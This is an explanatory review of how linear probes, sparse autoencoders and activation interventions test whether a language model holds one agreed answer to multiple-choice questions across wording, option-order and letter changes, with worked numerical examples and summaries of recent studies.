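# Linear probes and sparse features as evidence that a language model holds one agreed answer to a multiple-choice question

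## Multiple-choice prompts, activations, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are methods for reading information from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers often apply them to multiple-choice questions, because a short list of possible answers makes the output easy to score. A known weakness of the format is that models can favour particular letters, such as "A", and their answers can shift with the order of the options, the symbols in front of them and the length of their text. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) cites earlier studies that found these effects.

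A researcher can put the same question to a model under many conditions, which may differ in wording, option order, option letters, language, instructions or social setting. The agreed answer is the answer content, whatever its letter, that the model favours across a stated set of conditions. The model's activations might contain a single state, called an internal consensus representation, that encodes this answer in the same way under every condition and helps produce the output. This idea is a hypothesis that joins several separate lines of research, and it has not been established.

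### From the prompt to the answer letter

*Mind the Gap*, a study of how evaluators read answers from models, illustrates its subject with a chemistry question about silicon. In a slightly different wording and layout, the question looks like this:

```
Question: In which form does silicon mostly occur in nature?
Options:
(A) metallic element
(B) sulfide
(C) fluoride
(D) oxide

Answer: (
```

Before the model processes this text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, "D" is token 35, but "D" with a space in front is token 423. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the evaluator can either add a space to the prompt and look for token 35, or leave it out and look for token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, every model did better with the space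 inside the letter token. The gains were less than 2.5 percentage points but changed which model came first. On another benchmark, one large model gained more than 11 points. The silicon prompt above avoids this choice because it ends in an open bracket, so the bare letter comes next.

The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 36 in Qwen3-8B, the two models that Wong and colleagues study). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes an update and adds the update to what is already there:

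r(after the layer) = r(before the layer) + attention update + feedforward update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an assessment of "oxide" that the model computes in a middle layer can still be readable in the late layers.

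There is one residual stream per token position, and information moves only forward through the text. At the end of "(B) sulfide" the stream can hold an assessment of sulfide, but it cannot hold a comparison with oxide, because oxide comes later. Where in the prompt a researcher looks is thus as important as which layer. Most of the experiments on multiple-choice answers use one or more of these positions:

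| Position | Token in the silicon prompt | Text that can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| End of an option | line break after "(B) sulfide" | the question and the options so far |
| End of all options | line break after "(D) oxide" | the question and all four options |
| Last token before the answer | open bracket after "Answer:" | the whole prompt |

Papers differ in where they read activations. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also append a candidate answer to the question and read the activation at that answer's last token. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) audit sparse features in two small Gemma models in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They collect activations over the whole question or the whole block of options and keep each feature's highest value.

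At the last position the model multiplies the final residual vector by an unembedding matrix. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. An evaluator who cares only about the four letters can restrict the total to them:

p(D) = exp(z_D) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

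If the logits for A, B, C and D are 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and 3.0, their probabilities are about 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.79. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change these probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The most useful difference is the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong letter. If D is correct, the margin is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, which makes D about 7.4 times as probable as A. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the margin as a main measure, after pooling the different tokens that can stand for the same letter.

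The letter only labels an option, so if someone relabels oxide from D to A, a model with oxide as its firm answer should still favour oxide and output A instead of D. An internal signal that stays with the letter D, or with the last place in the list, is a format artifact. A probe can target either the letter or the content, which become readable at different points in the prompt.

### Directions and linear probes

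Most work of this kind relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a common formal version, in which an activation is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions:

r = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Each v is the direction of one concept, and its weight α measures how strongly the concept is present. If this is right, the dot product of r with v approximately measures the concept, and adding a multiple of v to r should make the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. A classic example is that, in word embeddings, the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

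Researchers disagree about how many of a network's features are linear directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the linear features. The survey therefore proposes that any such claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. One of its examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. A small model had learned to continue games of Othello, and linear probes on its activations could tell whether a stone was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time.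 Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which matched how the model encoded the board.

The survey also notes that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear signals in the middle layers. No theorem guarantees that the middle layers contain a linear direction for the answer to a multiple-choice question, so researchers have to test for one.

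A linear probe is the usual way of looking. It is a linear classifier that learns to predict a label from activations, while the language model itself stays as it was. For a yes-or-no label the formula is

p = sigmoid(w·r + b), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

where r is the activation, w a vector of learned weights of the same length and b a learned constant. In the silicon question, r could be the residual vector at the line break after an option, with the label 1 for oxide and 0 for the other three. If w·r + b comes to 1.4 after oxide, the probe gives that option a probability of 0.80. If it comes to −0.85 after sulfide, the probability is 0.30.

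The multi-class form predicts the answer's position from a single activation r, such as the one at the end of all options. Its weight matrix W has one row for each of the four positions in the list, and a softmax converts the four scores into probabilities: p = softmax(Wr + b). The label can come from the answer key or from the model's own output. These labels differ on questions the model gets wrong, so a probe for the correct answer differs from a probe for the model's choice. Evidence about an agreed answer requires a probe for the model's choice, because the agreed answer can be wrong.

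The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's check for this problem. They trained the same kind of probe on randomised labels, which it could fit only by memorising, and subtracted that score from the score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones.

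All the options of a question should also go on the same side of the split between training and test data. The four options of the silicon question share a topic, a wording and a single correct answer, so their activations are related. If some of them were in the training set and the rest in the test set, the probe could score better because it was trained on the same question. Wong and colleagues, who train on 90% of a set of 2,365 school science questions and test on the rest, keep each question's options together. When an experiment has several conditions, the same rule has to cover every reworded or reordered copy of a question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore split the original questions, roughly 60/20/20, and derive a much larger number of prompts from them.

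Plain accuracy is a poor score for a per-option probe. Three options in four are wrong, so a probe that rejects every option is right 75% of the time. Researchers use two other measures, and a made-up example shows how they differ. A probe gives the following scores to the options of two questions:

| Question | Score of the correct option | Scores of the wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
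| Second question | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct option scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. The two correct and six wrong options form 12 pairs. The correct option's score of 0.80 is higher than all six wrong scores, and the other correct option's 0.50 is higher than all but the 0.60 from the silicon question. AUROC is therefore 11/12, or 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions in which the correct option has the highest score. Here it is 100%, against a chance level of 25%. A probe can have a fairly high AUROC and still pick the wrong option in half of the questions. If the 0.40 in the second question were 0.55, top-1 accuracy would fall to 50%, but AUROC would fall only to 10/12, or 0.83.

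### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A linear probe needs labels to find a direction, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the motivation for SAEs is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One suggested cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. An SAE tries to separate these features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from a few of them.

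The network has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc(r − b_dec) + b_enc)

r̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation r into a much longer list f, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of f belongs to one sparse feature and gives its strength on the current token. The decoder multiplies each entry by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get r̂, an approximation of r. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

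loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Minimizing the reconstruction error ‖r − r̂‖² keeps the approximation close. The sparsity penalty ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ leaves few active features but loses information, while a low λ preserves the information but makes the features harder to interpret. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain, which later designs avoid. TopK SAEs, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features on each token.

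Typical dictionaries have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated feature labelling, and usually fewer than 1% of them are active on a given input. At the line break after "(D) oxide", an SAE with 16,384 features might rebuild the activation from about a hundred of them. One might respond to chemical compounds and another to the ends of list items. A feature would be relevant to the hypothesis of an agreed answer if it were active after "oxide" because the model favours oxide, and stayed active when the option moved up the list or the question appeared in French.

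An SAE does not reconstruct activations exactly. Ferrando and colleagues report findings that the error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations, and that it shifts next-token predictions much more than random noise does. The error could contain information about the answer that no feature would reveal. Many researchers now use ready-made SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents a public collection that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, and the audit by Nourbakhsh and colleagues uses it.

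Training gives a feature a direction but no name. Shu and colleagues describe two ways to name a feature. The first collects the texts on which the feature is most active and looks for what they share. The second compares the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the words the feature promotes. They illustrate both with a feature that promotes "food", "consumer" and "products" and is active on a passage about cooking starch. "Food" seems a fair label, though "consumer goods" might be another.

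Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. In the procedure of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model is given examples of a feature's strong and weak activity and writes a one-sentence description. A second model is given only that description and new snippets of text, and predicts where the feature will be active. AUROC measures how well it predicts. This tests whether the label fits, but *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) objects that such scores measure the quality of the explanation and cannot separate a genuine feature from a spurious pattern. The label is still a guess about what the examples share. In the silicon question, the correct option is also the last one and has the letter D. A feature that is active there could be labelled "correct answer" when it actually tracks the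 end of the list, and only testing it under a different condition would reveal the mistake.

### Changing activations

Probes and SAEs describe activations that the model has produced by itself. In an intervention, the experimenter alters an activation while the model is running to see whether the output changes.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. It uses a clean prompt, such as the silicon question, and a corrupted one, such as the same question with oxide and sulfide swapped, which makes B the correct letter. The model processes both prompts, then processes the corrupted one again with one activation, say the residual vector at the open bracket, taken from the clean run. If the logit of D is 3.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the patch has restored (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 of the difference. Wong and colleagues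 call this ratio faithfulness. They also patch along a probe's direction alone, setting w·r in the corrupted run to its value in the clean run and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, so that the patch changes only the signal the probe reads.

Ablation removes information by replacing an activation with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, so a change in the output may reflect the disruption more than the loss of information. Ablating a single sparse feature is a smaller change. If the feature has strength a and direction d, subtracting a·d from the residual vector removes the feature's contribution and leaves the other features and the reconstruction error in place.

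Steering adds a direction to the residual stream: r′ = r + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v may come from a probe, from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, or from an SAE. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known demonstration in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising its strength made the model write more about the bridge. In the silicon question, steering along a direction for oxide should raise the logit of whichever letter stands for oxide. If it still raises the logit of D after oxide has moved to option A, the direction represents the letter D rather than oxide.

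### Predicting an answer and causing it

A probe may predict the answer from information that the model does not use. If the correct options in a dataset tend to be longer than the wrong ones, a probe at the end of each option can do well by detecting length, whether or not length influences the letter the model produces. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a linguistic property from a model's activations even though the property was no help with the task in the training data. Showing that an answer is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, therefore leaves its role in the computation open. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from input to activation, from its use, the step from activation to output. Probes give evidence about formation, while evidence about use has to come from interventions and holds for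 the model, position and dataset tested.

A successful intervention is not sufficient evidence either. A direction that simply raises the logit of D will change the model's output on many questions, even though it has nothing to do with oxide. For a state to be an internal consensus representation, a probe would have to recover the favoured content from it under every condition, and changing that same state would have to move the model's choice from one content to another, whatever letters the options carry.

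## What it means for a model to hold an agreed answer

In work on language models, "consensus" can refer to how strongly a model's outputs agree, to the answer they agree on, or to an internal state that encodes this answer. A model can have some of these without the others. Suppose a model answers the silicon question with "oxide" 95% of the time in English and "sulfide" 95% of the time in French. Its outputs agree strongly within each language, but not on one answer across both. Another model might answer "oxide" in both languages through unrelated computations, so that no single state encodes the answer. The hypothesis of an internal consensus representation is about such a state, but researchers have to start from the outputs to look for it, because a probe needs a label to predict.

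### The answer measure and its concentration

A model can express one answer in many ways. It might write "D", "oxide", or a paragraph about quartz that ends in the word "oxide". The answer measure m(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, summed over every output y that expresses it:

m(a) = Σ p(y), over all outputs y that express a

The term comes from Yu and colleagues, who obtain the measure in two ways. For free text, they sample many outputs and sort them by answer. For multiple-choice questions with single-token letters, they take the measure directly from the softmax over the letters, because the letter fixes the answer whatever text follows.

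The concentration C is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C = Σ m(a)²

The chance that two independent samples from the model both give answer a is m(a) × m(a). Adding this up over all answers gives C, the chance that the two samples match. With four options, C lies between 0.25, when the model spreads its probability evenly, and 1, when it always gives the same answer. The fraction of sample pairs that match is an estimate of C. If ten samples contain one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, 22 of the 45 pairs match, which gives 0.49. Summing the squared frequencies would give 0.54, which is too high because it also compares each sample with itself.

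Concentration does not depend on which answer is most likely, so it stays the same if oxide and sulfide swap their probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20. It also doesn't describe anything inside the model. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use the probability of the most likely answer, which is closely related to C, and call it the model's "internal consensus". They estimate it by sampling answers and counting how many match the majority, so it is a property of the outputs despite its name.

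Before comparing conditions, a researcher has to translate letters back into contents. A model might ignore the options and always give A a probability of 0.97 and each other letter 0.01. Suppose A stands for oxide in one version of the silicon question and for sulfide in another, where the two have swapped places. Two samples, one from each version, would have the same letter 94% of the time but the same content only 2% of the time. Comparing letters can also make a consistent model seem to contradict itself, because a model that always chooses oxide would output a different letter in each version.

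### A worked example

Suppose a model faces one question under three conditions. After translation from letters, its probabilities for the contents a, b, c and d are:

| Condition | a | b | c | d | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.535 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.455 |

The average concentration is 0.473, which is how often two samples from the same condition match. For samples from different conditions, the match rate is the sum, over all contents, of the product of each content's probabilities in the two conditions. For conditions 1 and 2, this is 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.460. It is 0.335 for conditions 1 and 3 and 0.380 for conditions 2 and 3, so the average across the three pairs is only 0.392.

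The gap between 0.473 and 0.392 measures how much the answer measure moves from one condition to another. For any two conditions i and j,

(Cᵢ + Cⱼ)/2 − Σ mᵢ(a)mⱼ(a) = ½ Σ [mᵢ(a) − mⱼ(a)]²

The right-hand side is zero only when the two conditions give identical probabilities. Here most of the gap comes from conditions 1 and 3, which favour different contents.

None of these figures shows which content wins. Content a wins two of the three conditions. It also wins if we average the logits, with a probability of about 0.52 to about 0.37 for b. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying each content's three probabilities, taking the cube root, and rescaling so that the four results add up to 1.

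| Summary | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 0.473 | How often do two samples match if the condition stays the same? |
| Agreement between conditions | 0.392 | How often do they match if the condition changes? |
| Count of conditions won | a, two of three | Which content is most often the favourite? |
| Averaged logits | a, 0.52 to 0.37 | Which content has the most support when its strength in each condition counts? |

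The two ways of choosing a winner agree here, but they can differ. If condition 3 gave b a probability of 0.85 and the other contents 0.05 each, a would still win two of the three conditions, but averaging the logits would put b ahead by about 0.51 to 0.35. Anyone making a claim about "the agreed answer" therefore has to state both the set of conditions and the rule for combining them.

Yu and colleagues average logits because they assume that an option's logit is the logarithm of its underlying probability, plus a constant for the particular order, plus an effect of its position in the list. If every content occupies every position equally often, all contents receive the same total position effect, and it cancels out. Averaging probabilities does not remove the effect. For example, in a question with two options, the model's underlying preference for oxide might be 2 logits, or a probability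 of 0.88, and being listed first might add 2 logits to an option's lead over the other. The model then gives oxide a probability of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. These probabilities average 0.74, while the corresponding logits, 4 and 0, average to the original 2.

This averaging only works if position affects every content equally. If there are also effects specific to each content, and they are no larger than ε after averaging, the order of two contents is guaranteed only when their averaged logits differ by more than 2ε. In the worked example, a leads b by 0.34, so leftover effects of 0.17 in opposite directions would be enough to produce a tie. Three conditions also cannot put four contents in every position equally often. For changes of wording, language or social setting, there is no general reason to expect the effects to cancel.

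### Agreement, truth and other people's opinions

An agreed answer can be false. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four financial datasets, three of them multiple-choice. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including new option orders, new letters, paraphrases and translations, with three variants of each kind. Highly consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time, and the rest about 34%. But most answers were highly consistent, so that group contained 60% of the 2,014 errors. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The figure was 100% when only the order or letters of the options changed.

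Negation, one of the ten alterations, does not belong in a test of an agreed answer because it reverses the meaning of the question. A model that repeats its old answer after negation has failed to account for the change. The alterations that preserve meaning are enough for this test.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely response. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Small neural networks trained on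 the models' activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, but stayed well above chance.

Agreement can still be useful as a training signal. Samanta and colleagues had copies of a small model debate a question, then trained the model to prefer the reasoning behind the majority answer, without using an answer key. The accuracy of one Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 30% to 51% on a set of mathematics questions. The majority was right often enough to improve the model, but the copies could still have agreed firmly on wrong answers to many questions.

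A model's probabilities can be stable without favouring any answer. *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether a model's probabilities remain coherent when its input changes, includes a reference model that ignores the question and gives every possible answer the same probability. This model's coherence score is 89.4%, although its accuracy is at chance. In the worked example's terms, its concentration on a four-option question would be 0.25 both within and between conditions, so the gap would be zero, and there would be no agreed answer for a probe to find.

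A majority opinion stated in the prompt is a fact about the input, like the order of the options, rather than an answer the model holds. If a prompt reports that most people chose sulfide, the model may repeat "sulfide" because it has changed its assessment or because it is copying the reported view, and the output is the same in both cases. A probe trained only on such prompts could learn to detect the option that the prompt attributes to the majority. To separate the model's own answer from the reported one, an experimenter can keep the question fixed and vary the option that the supposed majority supports.

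Debates between copies of a model mix the two kinds of agreement. In the main experiments of Samanta and colleagues, three copies answer independently, then read one another's reasoning and answer again. Matching answers in the first round reflect the model's own tendency to give the same answer repeatedly, but matches in the second round also reflect what each copy has just read, so they do not estimate the chance that two independent samples agree.

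### From matching outputs to an internal state

Even perfect agreement in the outputs leaves open how the model produces them. The best behavioural evidence for something like a single underlying answer comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case had one unknown yes-or-no fact and 16 prompts about it, which asked for probabilities, ratings, decisions or bets. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number z per case, their estimate of the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision j the formula was

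logit p(yes on prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Each prompt could have its own threshold and sensitivity, but a higher z always had to make "yes" more likely. For highly capable models, z values inferred from some responses ranked the remaining responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models' responses were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of z alone gave no detectable improvement.

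Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether such a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Their z is part of a statistical model of the outputs, and sixteen separate mechanisms that had all learned from the same facts could produce the same pattern. They also had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. The particular reasoning text explained about half of the variation between answers to the same case, so an agreed answer measured before the model reasons may differ from the one it reaches afterwards.

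Finding a state that accompanies the agreed answer would not show that the model holds that answer either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and is always right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A state that accompanies "oxide" in the silicon question may equally correlate with the letter D, the end of the list, or the answer most chemistry websites give. Landau and Keren favour one philosophical response, which is that what a state represents depends partly on its function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it.

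### Five tests

A consensus representation should be decodable, use the same code across conditions, be distinct from format, help produce the output, and be capable of error. Most of these tests have counterparts in two philosophical proposals. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding says that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) judge whether an internal state resembles a belief by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, all of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

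Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like state to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. This standard does not apply directly to an agreed answer, which only has to be the one the model favours. Researchers can still use accuracy on easy questions to check that they are reading the state correctly.

Decodability is the easiest test. It requires a probe to predict the agreed answer on new inputs, which matches Harding's criterion of information.

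A model uses the same code across conditions if one fixed probe works under all of them. If separate probes trained on English and French prompts both succeed, the answer is decodable in both languages but might have a different code in each. The stricter test is to train a probe on English and apply the same weights to French. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement across subjects, and they count a direction that means "true" for one subject and "false" for another as two codes. They also expect a belief-like state to survive rephrasing, but earlier probes for truth did not always work on rephrased statements. One such method scored over 80% on simple factual statements and 40 to 60% once the data included negated ones.

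With multiple-choice questions, it is less obvious what should stay the same. One question has "oxide" among its options and another has "Paris", so no single direction can represent every answer. A probe can test for a general mark of the favoured option by applying the same weights at the end of each option. Or it can detect the content itself, such as a direction for "oxide", to test whether that direction plays the same role whenever the question appears in a new form. Evidence for a general mark is not by itself evidence for a state that specifies the content.

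Moving "oxide" from option D to option A tests whether a state is distinct from format, but other alternative explanations are harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can only test for truth on settled facts, where "true" largely coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" or "true and easy to verify online". The agreed answer is similarly hard to separate from other properties, such as being the option with the most familiar words. Accidental matches may be more likely in larger models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size.

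The test of use requires an intervention, which in Harding's version must reduce what every plausible probe can read about the property while leaving other properties roughly unchanged. No experimenter can check every probe or property, so Harding treats this as an ideal that real experiments approximate. The output must then get worse "in an expected way". If a model has to choose between "is" and "are", removing information about whether the subject is singular should move the probabilities towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else. In the silicon question, weakening the state for oxide should reduce the model's preference for oxide over the other options. If the model stops producing letters at all, we learn little about the answer.

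The last test, that the state can be wrong, is the most disputed. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from an absence of information. If a model firmly believes that silicon mostly occurs as a sulfide, the state should encode sulfide and not merely fail to encode oxide. Changing only that state to oxide should then improve the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein think beliefs need no separate criterion for this, since any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion as part of a general account, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a particular task. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task.

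Despite these objections, the test is still needed in practice for multiple-choice questions. The task is explicit, and only questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer can distinguish a state for its agreed answer from a state for the correct answer. On those questions, the probe or feature reading should match the model's answer instead of the answer key.

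## The view that models pick an option before they pick its letter

The simplest way a model could hold an agreed answer is by solving multiple-choice questions in two steps. It would first pick an option, such as oxide, and then find the letter that stands for it. Changing the letters would affect only the second step, so the state left by the first would stay the same. Evidence for this division has built up since 2023 and makes the best case for a shared answer state, although one of the central experiments had an awkward result for this view.

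### Attention heads that fetch a letter

The early evidence concerned the second step and depends on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. At each token position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, a key, at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to the key's position, and the more information it copies from there into the residual stream at the query's position.

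*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on six MMLU topics that it handled well. Results from smaller models in the same family suggested that giving the letter is a separate difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, but 32% when the evaluators scored the text of the options instead. The largest model scored 68% with letters and 65% with option text.

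In the large model, 45 components supplied 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's logit. They include what Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. A label such as "D" comes before the text it introduces, so its activation cannot contain an assessment of that text. Most of the information about which label to attend to must therefore come from elsewhere. In a preliminary analysis, Lieberum and colleagues traced it to other heads, which they named content gatherers. These attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text and pass information from there to the correct letter heads.

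The two groups might be passing on a list position, such as "the fourth item in the list". Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce the correct letter heads' behaviour on ordinary questions, and the keys for A, B, C and D formed four separate clusters. If these dimensions encoded only list position, they should work equally well with other labels, but with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without intervention, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions therefore encoded partly list position and partly the familiar letters.

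Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers at which a model selects the letter. They ran two versions of a question, with the correct option in different positions, and replaced the last token's activation in one run with its activation from the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 24 switched the output to the other version's letter, and a single attention head in that layer caused most of the effect. Later layers mainly raised the probability of the letter the model had already selected.

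A further stage appeared when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. The middle layers of Olmo first favoured A, B, C or D, although none of these letters was in the prompt, and the correct symbols took over only at layer 29. That layer was also decisive when Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the labels from letters to numbers without moving the correct option. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also found that the position could be separated from the output letter in many layers.

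### Reading the winning option before the letter

These experiments concentrated on the last token before the answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt point out that this can miss a choice the model made earlier in the prompt. They therefore examined the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B throughout the list of options.

They used ARC-Easy, the school science questions described earlier, and a colour-copying task with 100 questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", each followed by four colours. Earlier versions of this task named a familiar object, such as a banana, so a model could answer from memory. With "this object", it has to copy the colour from the prompt and find the right label.

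Wong and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The activations at the label tokens clustered by the label's place in the list. Within each cluster, labels that followed the correct option were separate from the others, most clearly in the middle layers. The activations at a label therefore seem to encode whether the previous option was correct. In the colour task, however, the correct option is also the only one that repeats a word from the question, so the activations could be encoding the repetition instead. ARC-Easy largely avoids this problem, but the separation appeared there only in some layers.

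A more targeted test used a per-option probe, which scored each option for correctness at the line break after it. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and remained strong to the end. It was trained only on science questions but also worked on the colour task, where its AUROC and top-1 accuracy were both 1.0 from layer 12 onwards in Llama and from layer 20 onwards in Qwen. The probe therefore probably hadn't just learned to detect the vocabulary of science questions. But both sets used the same template, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on questions in a different format.

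The second probe had four classes and predicted the winner from a single activation. Wong and colleagues trained it at the end of the options and at each token of the answer prefix, "Answer: (". At the end of the options, the winner became readable in the middle layers, before the model had processed the prefix. At the prefix tokens, the winner remained hard to read until the late layers, where accuracy rose sharply.

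So far, "the winner" could mean either an option or a letter. In the training prompts the first option is always A and the fourth always D, so a probe that outputs its fourth class might have detected "the fourth option" or "the letter D". Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in place. The silicon question might then have these options:

```
(C) metallic element
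(A) sulfide
(D) fluoride
(B) oxide
```

Oxide is still the fourth option, but its letter is now B, the letter of the second class in training. Without retraining the probe, the researchers scored its predictions twice, once against the position of the winner and once against its new letter:

| What the activation encodes | Class the probe predicts | Scored against position (fourth) | Scored against letter (B) |
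|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the winning option | fourth | right | wrong |
| Output letter | second | wrong | right |

Randomly shuffling four options leaves the chosen option with its original letter a quarter of the time, so a probe that reads only position should match the letters about 25% of the time.

At the end of the options, accuracy against the letters collapsed in every layer, while accuracy against the positions stayed high in the middle layers. In the answer prefix, accuracy against the letters approached its maximum in late layers, while accuracy against the positions collapsed close to the point where the model produces its answer. Information about the winning option therefore appears before the output letter, in a form that does not depend on the option's letter.

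This is strong evidence for two kinds of signal, but the earlier one encodes the answer's position in the list ("fourth") rather than its content ("oxide"). If oxide moved to the top of the list, the same agreed answer would require a different state, "first", and interpreting that state would require the list. The per-option signal is a better candidate for a code that stays the same across option orders. It uses one set of weights at the end of every option, so a high score could move with oxide.

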